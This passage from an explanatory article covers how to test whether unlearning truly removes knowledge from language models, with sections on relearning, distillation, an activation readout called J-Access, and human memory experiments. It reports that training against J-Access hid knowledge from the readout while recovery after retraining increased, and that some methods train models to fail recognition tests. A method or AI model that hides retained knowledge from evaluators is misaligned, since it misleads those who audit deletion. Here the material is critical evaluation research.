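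Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because a method can make a model harder to train without removing what it knows. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text to resist fine-tuning. When they tried a wider range of training settings, the model's accuracy returned to the level that the original model reached with fine-tuning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring unlearning by the delay before a model relearns, and introduces a method designed to lengthen that delay. When a method aims to slow relearning, a delay under one set of training conditions is weak evidence of erasure.

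### Distillation after unlearning

If the remaining knowledge is in the old weights, a developer can replace them. Lee and colleagues first made a model unlearn a skill. They then distilled it, training a new model from random weights to reproduce its outputs. The new model relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

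In the small network above, distillation transfers the product a × b but not a itself. The new model can learn any knowledge that still shows in the old model's outputs, so the first unlearning step has to work well. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain. Distillation after RMU also gave weaker protection. A sensitive recognition test should therefore be more useful here than in ordinary unlearning, because it could show what the new model could pick up from the old one.

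Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The parameter α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. A larger α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining.

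The results on WMDP were less clear. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B for both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest the cause was too little distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

Another approach is to prepare for removal during pretraining by confining chosen knowledge to designated weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that removal with this method withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does.

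### Predicting recovery from activations

Relearning experiments require a separate training run for every model and setting. Song, Liu and colleagues (*Measure, Don't Optimize*, 2026) tested whether an internal readout called J-Access could predict the results of these experiments. J-Access uses a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network would make more likely in the output.

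The prompts concern a forgotten TOFU author without naming them. J-Access counts the author as accessible if part of the name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any of the layers and positions examined. It uses only prompts to which the model doesn't respond with the name, so it measures information that the output leaves out. If A is the share of prompts with an accessible author, the score is

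J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

For instance, if A is 60% in the original model, 10% in the retrained reference and 45% in the unlearned model, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference, and 1 means it matches the original.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public models unlearned with eight methods. Access was above the reference's level in 85% of them, and the median score was 0.69. Models trained to answer "I don't know" by ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 1.00, as if only their answers had changed. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO, whereas Goel and colleagues found the opposite order. These medians cover many training settings, some weak, and may reflect the settings more than the methods.

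The researchers then retrained a subset of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They measured the share of answers that came back and subtracted the share that came back in the reference model after the same training. The table shows how J-Access, measured before retraining, correlated with this difference across models.

| Outcome and comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
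| Answers recovered, all models | +0.35 |
| Answers recovered, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Answers recovered, within each method, with J-Access also counting words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Training steps until recovery | −0.70 |
| Models that passed an output test of forgetting | +0.18 |

J-Access is therefore a better predictor of how fast a model recovers than of how much it recovers. The last row matters most for an evaluator, because a model that fails the output test needs no further investigation. Among the models that passed, J-Access was a weak predictor.

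J-Access did not predict which individual facts would return after retraining. In the analysis Song and colleagues had specified in advance, its AUC was 0.504, no better than guessing. The probability of the answer before retraining did little better, at 0.582. Their explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks a route to the answers that many facts share, retraining reopens it, and what happens during retraining determines which facts come back. Someone who asks for one fact to be deleted could therefore learn little about that fact from the model's J-Access score.

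J-Access also failed as a training target. Penalising a model for high J-Access during unlearning lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of answers that returned after retraining from 28.3% to 38.7%. The knowledge had become harder for the readout to detect. Recognition tests may have the same problem. DF-MCQ directly trains models to score near chance on multiple-choice questions, and no one appears to have compared their relearning speed with that of a retrained reference.

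## Human memory experiments and where they do not carry over

The idea that a language model might recognise facts it can't recall comes from research on people. Models sometimes follow the human pattern. For example, Davidson and colleagues' models could still verify facts they no longer stated. But unlearning works differently from human forgetting, so evaluators need to check each human finding in models before relying on it.

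| Finding in people | Does it apply to unlearned models? |
|---|---|
| Recognition usually detects more than recall | Often, unless the unlearning method trains against recognition questions |
| People sometimes recall words they failed to recognise | Yes, as a warning about relying on recognition tests alone |
| People usually forget wording sooner than meaning | Not reliably |
| People can relearn items faster even when they neither recall nor recognise them | Probably |
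| An instruction to forget harms recall more than recognition | No, because unlearning changes the weights directly |

### What a recognition score measures

In 1967, the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of one old and one new picture and asked which they had seen before. They chose correctly 98% of the time. In similar tests, the figures were 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences. Nobody would expect people to list hundreds of pictures from memory, so the recognition test revealed far more than a recall test could have.

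Orhan claims that even small language models beat Shepard's participants, but the two tasks differ. Shepard's participants had to choose between two items, and people who do this many times will sometimes lose concentration or answer by mistake. Orhan compared the models' losses himself and counted even the smallest difference, so the models did not have to choose. A closer human equivalent would be to measure a bodily response to each item, as in the Concealed Information Test, and take the stronger response as the answer. Orhan also searched for the training settings that gave the best memory, whereas Shepard's participants saw each picture once for a few seconds.

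The two kinds of test differ even more when people answer yes or no. People then need a decision criterion, a level of familiarity above which they say yes, and if it is strict they say no to items they remember only weakly. *Explicit Memory for Unattended Words* describes an example. In earlier yes/no tests, people typically said yes about as often to words they had seen without paying attention as to words they had never seen. When participants could also indicate their confidence, the proportions of yes answers still matched, but the confidence of their "no" answers differed between old and new words, which showed that they had kept some memory of the old words that counting yes answers did not detect.

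People's criteria can also drift. In some experiments, participants became more inclined to call words old as time passed, whether or not they had studied the words. An experimenter who looked only at the studied words could mistake this for good memory.

A language model also has a criterion when it answers yes/no questions, as the WHP+ model's constant yes answers illustrate, but a loss comparison doesn't involve one.

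Shepard's test also measures a different kind of memory from a benchmark such as WMDP. His participants already knew common words like *chair*, and had to say which words they had just seen. Psychologists call memory for such an event episodic, and general knowledge semantic. WMDP tests semantic knowledge, since the task is to choose the true answer, whether or not the model remembers reading it. Loss comparisons and DE-COP are closer to Shepard's test because they aim to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. Human results on recognising studied items therefore apply more directly to those methods than to questions about facts.

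### Words that people recall but do not recognise

Recognition is usually easier than recall, but psychologists have found exceptions. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they made no mistakes on two trials. When he then tested their recognition of the second word in each pair, they missed about 10% of these words, although they had just learned to produce all of them. In 1973, Tulving and Donald Thomson reported that people failed to recognise many recently memorised words that they later recalled, and other researchers have found the same.

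Tulving explains this by the cues each test provides. The first word of a pair can remind people of the second better than seeing the second word reminds them that it was on the list. Practice may also contribute, since his participants had practised producing the second word from the first but not recognising it alone. Chen and colleagues' models, which had practised multiple choice, showed the opposite pattern.

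A language model's access to a fact may likewise depend on the setting in which it learned the fact. On one benchmark, much of the apparent knowledge of Khan and colleagues' original LLaVA model depended on the order in which it had seen the options. A model could therefore fail a multiple-choice question about a fact but produce that fact when prompted with the opening of the original passage. Because recognition accuracy is not an upper limit on what a model retains, evaluators who find no sign of recognition should still run recall tests, including some that begin with the trained text.

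### Memory for wording and meaning

Psychologists generally accept that people soon forget the exact wording of what they hear, even when they remember its meaning. There are exceptions, and people in one experiment remembered the exact words of the previous day's conversations very well. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, describe an account that distinguishes verbatim traces of surface details from gist traces of meaning. When the verbatim trace is weak, people reconstruct the details from the gist and may mistake something new for a memory because it fits. After studying *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream*, for example, they often believe they also saw *sleep*.

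If language models forgot the way people do, a foil that preserves a sentence's meaning would be a poor test of what remains after unlearning, because the model would lose its ability to reject the foil while it still knew what the sentence meant. But Orhan's results with single-synonym foils suggest that models can be much better than people at remembering exact wording.

Unlearning might remove wording before meaning, as human forgetting does, but for a different reason. Gradient ascent and NPO act on particular texts, whereas a method that trains a model to reject a fact in many phrasings might affect the meaning more. Evaluators therefore can't assume that models forget in the same order as people, and need to test wording and meaning separately.

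Human experiments are more useful for choosing foils. In *Word repetitions in sentence recognition*, Murnane and Shiffrin (1991) had 97 students read sentences such as "The alert boy found the magic sword" for eight seconds each, then judge test items as old or new. In one condition, each foil was a studied sentence with one word replaced by a word that had not appeared in the study list. In another, each foil combined one word from each of five studied sentences. Both kinds of foil made sense, so the students couldn't reject them as nonsense. A third condition tested single words.

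The results include hits, the share of studied items that students called old, and false alarms, the share of foils that they called old. From these Murnane and Shiffrin calculated signal detection theory's measure of how well the students could tell the two apart:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal scale. A d′ of zero means that students could not distinguish studied items from foils.

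| Test | Hits and false alarms, each word studied once | d′ | Hits and false alarms, each word studied in three sentences | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 73%, 22% | 1.38 | 82%, 17% | 1.85 |
| Sentences, with one new word in the foil | 68%, 19% | 1.34 | 61%, 21% | 1.09 |
| Sentences, with studied words rearranged in the foil | 66%, 19% | 1.29 | 59%, 33% | 0.67 |

When each word had appeared only once, the students did almost equally well with both kinds of sentence foil. A foil with one new word kept four words of a studied sentence together, but the students could reject it just by noticing the new word, which was unfamiliar in the context of the experiment. Rearranged foils broke up every studied combination but contained only familiar words, so the students had to remember which words belonged together.

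Rearranged foils became much harder to reject when each word had appeared in three different sentences. Some of the added difficulty may come from the longer lists, which grew from 10 sentences to 30. But performance on the same lists fell less when the foil contained a new word.

These results suggest that a foil's difficulty depends on how familiar the replacement words are as well as how many there are. For an unlearned language model, an experimenter could take replacements from other sentences in the forget set. If unlearning has made the forget set's vocabulary less probable overall, the drop would then affect the original and the foil more equally. A remaining preference for the original would be better evidence that the model retains information about which words occurred together. The experimenter would still need the retrained reference, because some word combinations are more natural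 than others.

The experiment doesn't show how memory for wording changes over time, because the students took each test soon after studying the sentences. They also judged one sentence at a time and never had to choose between a sentence and its altered copy, whereas a loss comparison uses a language model's loss on both versions.

### Relearning what people no longer recognise

Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to measure memory in the nineteenth century, but relearning is hard to compare with other tests. It isn't obvious whether saving half the usual learning trials shows better or worse memory than recalling six words out of ten. In the 1970s, the psychologist Thomas Nelson developed a more direct comparison using pairs such as 17–*queen*.

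Participants in Nelson's procedure learn pairs of numbers and nouns and return later for a memory test. The experimenter takes the pairs they have forgotten, keeps about half unchanged and rearranges the rest. If someone has forgotten 44–*book* and 96–*chair*, the rearranged pairs might be 44–*chair* and 96–*book*. Participants then study the unchanged and rearranged pairs once. They have already seen all the numbers and nouns, so better performance on the unchanged pairs must come from a remaining link between a number and its noun.

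Nelson reported in 1978 that people showed savings in relearning even for pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that his design favoured relearning because his participants had learned the pairs through recall tests and he also measured savings with a recall test, while recognition was an unfamiliar format. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs through recognition tests instead.

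The students returned after two, three or four weeks. They failed to recall 581 of the 700 pairs the group had learned, and they recognised only 84 of those 581. The table shows how they performed after studying the old or rearranged pairs once.

| Test after relearning | Neither recalled nor recognised: old pairs | Neither recalled nor recognised: new pairs | Recognised but not recalled: old pairs | Recognised but not recalled: new pairs |
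|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall within eight seconds | 38.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| Recall without a time limit | 38.3% | 31.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |
| Recognition | 46.0% | 33.7% | 62.5% | 43.2% |

The advantage for the old pairs appeared in all three tests, even among pairs that students had neither recalled nor recognised. The evidence was weakest for recall without a time limit, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05. Part of the difference may have arisen because old links made the rearranged pairs harder to learn, but that too would require some trace of the old links to have survived.

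Groninger and Groninger conclude that relearning is a more sensitive measure than recognition. Their results don't fully establish this, because the recognition test was demanding. Students had to match 20 numbers with 20 nouns, so random matching would get about 5% of pairs right. If a weak trace raised the chance of a correct match to 15%, students would still miss 85% of such pairs, and all the missed pairs would count as unrecognised. Over hundreds of pairs, however, the increase from 5% to 15% would be easy to detect.

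The experiment therefore compares one recognition attempt per pair with savings averaged over many pairs. It shows that a memory can survive a failed recognition test, but another recognition test might have detected some of the same traces. The same problem can arise with language models if an evaluator selects facts that the model failed to recognise once and treats any later savings as evidence of knowledge that no recognition test could detect.

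One possible reason for faster relearning is that seeing a pair again brings back an idea that once connected its two parts. Groninger and Groninger give the example of someone who remembers 49–*money* by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. After several weeks, the number alone may not bring the gold rush to mind, but seeing it with *money* might. Something similar may happen in language models, since the old weights of Lee and colleagues' bilingual model helped it relearn Korean.

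But the size of human savings is not a benchmark for models. Groninger and Groninger gave students one more look at each pair, while an evaluator can make a model's training step any size.

### Instructions to forget

Experiments on directed forgetting look like a close human equivalent of unlearning. In the list method, people study a list of words and are then told to remember or forget it. In the first of two experiments in *List-method directed forgetting*, Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021) had 400 students each study 16 nouns. They told half the students to remember the list. For the other half, they simulated a software crash, said the program had shown the wrong words, and asked the students to forget them.

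Half the students in each group then studied a second list, while the others counted backwards for the same amount of time. The researchers then tested everyone's recall of the first list, including the students told to forget it. The forget instruction lowered recall only when students had learned a second list, and it did so both after a short delay and after 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested recognition and found no loss of memory for the first list after 3 minutes, 20 minutes or 24 hours. Many earlier experiments had produced the same contrast between recall and recognition after short delays.

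Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that people inhibit access to the first list while learning the second, and seeing the words again in a recognition test removes the inhibition. Another is that the instruction changes people's mental context, so they have fewer reminders of the first list when they try to recall it. A third is that people stop rehearsing the first list. The recognition results count against this third explanation, because less rehearsal should weaken the memory itself and harm recognition too.

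In other experiments, instructions to forget did lower recognition. *Where is the forgetting with list-method directed forgetting in recognition?* reports this effect in three experiments in which the context of the original list mattered more to the test. It attributes the usual absence of an effect to the typical conditions of recognition tests. In *Long-Term Recognition and Recall Following Directed Forgetting*, MacLeod (1975) gave remember and forget instructions for categories of items, and the forget instruction lowered both recognition and cued recall. The difference was the same after a week as in an immediate test. In his second experiment, a difference in recognition remained after two weeks.

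The timing of the instruction may explain some of these differences. When people receive an instruction after each item, they can wait for it before deciding whether to rehearse the item. This method usually lowers recognition as well as recall. In the list method, the instruction comes after people have studied the whole list, so they can do less to avoid learning it.

The contrast between recall and recognition does not carry over to unlearning. People told to forget respond however they can, but an optimiser changes a model's weights to meet a chosen training objective. If that objective directly targets multiple-choice answers, as DF-MCQ's does, recognition can fall at least as much as recall. No human experiment on forgetting involves a comparable intervention.

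An instruction in a prompt is a better equivalent of directed forgetting, because it leaves the weights unchanged. When Dingeto told models to answer wrongly, PIR could still identify many of the answers they knew. The comparison is imperfect because the models had to give wrong answers on purpose, whereas people in directed-forgetting experiments later try to recall the words.

Human forgetting in the list method also depends on learning something else, but this similarity to unlearning by replacement is not enough to show that the same process occurs in people and models. Abel and colleagues' second list consisted of unrelated nouns, whereas unlearning by replacement teaches the model new answers to the same questions.

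### Memory for text in the prompt

In several studies, language models took classic human memory tests with the study material in the prompt, where it remained available while they answered. The results can look like human memory or forgetting, but they concern the use of information in the prompt, while unlearning concerns information stored in a model's weights.

*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) repeated one of Tulving's experiments with Mistral 7B, a small language model. The model received a list of 48 common words. In the recognition test, it had to say whether a cue was on the list. In the recall test, it had to name a word from the list that was associated with the cue. The immediate version put the list and question in the same prompt, while the delayed version presented the list at the start of a conversation. The table gives the immediate results first, then the delayed results.

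| Cue | People who called the cue old | Model answers that called the cue old | People who recalled a list word | Model answers with a list word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word on the list | 78% → 71% | 100% → 46% | 69% → 60% | 46% → 0% |
| Strong associate | 15% → 20% | 0% → 47% | 54% → 37% | 49% → 40% |
| Rhyme | 9% → 15% | 0% → 50% | 20% → 31% | 18% → 1% |
| Unrelated word | 8% → 18% | 0% → 41% | 4% → 2% | 8% → 0% |

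The model's recognition was perfect in the immediate test. In the delayed test, it answered yes about as often to new words as to list words, so it showed no sign of recognising the list words. When cued with a strong associate, it still named a list word 40% of the time, but this may not reflect memory of the list, because a model that had never seen the list could name the same word as a common associate of the cue.

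Chauvet also asked for the first word, the second word and so on up to the twentieth. None of the model's delayed answers was correct, and in one run they were all fruits from another list. Asking the same questions without supplying the list would have shown how many answers the model could guess. This would serve the same purpose as the retrained reference in unlearning, but would require no training.

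Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of invented objects and locations, then asked whether particular pairs had appeared. The foils recombined the same objects and locations. As the number of associations for each item rose from 1 to 20, the model's hit rate stayed between about 97% and 99%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 53%.

Murnane and Shiffrin found a similar rise in false alarms when words had appeared in several sentences. Their students also recognised fewer of the studied sentences, but GPT-4.1 did not. Part of the model's difficulty came from the length of the conversation, which grew with each question. Its false-alarm rate rose from 13% near the beginning of the test to 65% near the end.

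GPT-4.1 was also less likely than people to mistake new words that fitted a list's theme for studied ones. It accepted 11% of new words closely related to the studied words, such as *sleep*, compared with 5% of other new words. Two smaller models accepted none of the related words. The exact words were still in the prompt, so the models did not have to reconstruct them from their general meaning.

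Current models often remember text in a prompt far better than people could. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The models performed almost perfectly on all ten. When asked to repeat digits, people managed 6.88 on average, while every model could repeat 20. Asking the models to imitate people with limited memories had little consistent effect.

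The models' scores came closer to human scores when each model had a memory with room for only four entries. The model wrote brief notes in this memory and then answered from them without access to the original text, so it lost details it had not written down. The models still did not always forget the same kinds of things as people.

None of these results shows whether unlearning has removed a fact from the weights. A developer can remove a fact from a prompt by deleting the text, and anyone could read the notes in Wang and colleagues' system to check what information remained, but weights contain no readable list of stored facts. A model that has lost a fact from its weights may also still answer correctly if the prompt includes that fact.

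Prompt-based tests can still help evaluators interpret a failure. If an unlearned model answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly, the evaluator can state the relevant fact in the prompt and ask again. If the model again fails to choose the right answer, it may be refusing, or its ability to follow the question may be damaged. If it succeeds, it can do the task, but the evaluator still needs other tests to find out whether the fact remains in the weights.

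### Comparing a model with its copies

Psychologists cannot compare a person with an identical copy who never learned an item, so human experiments have no equivalent of a retrained reference. Nelson's rearranged pairs and the innocent participants in the Concealed Information Test are substitutes. These comparisons can show that groups of people or items differ, but not exactly how one person would have answered without a particular memory. The retrained reference comes close to showing this for a language model trained on a benchmark such as TOFU.

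Testing can also change a person's memory. Groninger and Groninger used their unusual matching test partly because showing students a correct pair among a few alternatives might have acted as another study trial. They also had to give the recall test before the recognition test, and both before relearning. Asking a language model a question does not change its weights, so an evaluator can give it every test from the same starting point.

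This lets an evaluator examine the question that the human relearning experiments left open. The evaluator could look for facts on which the unlearned model matches the retrained reference across many recognition tests, with different foils and wordings, and then train copies of both models on those facts. If the unlearned model consistently learned them faster, and the two models learned comparable new facts at the same speed, that would be evidence of traces that all the recognition tests did not detect.
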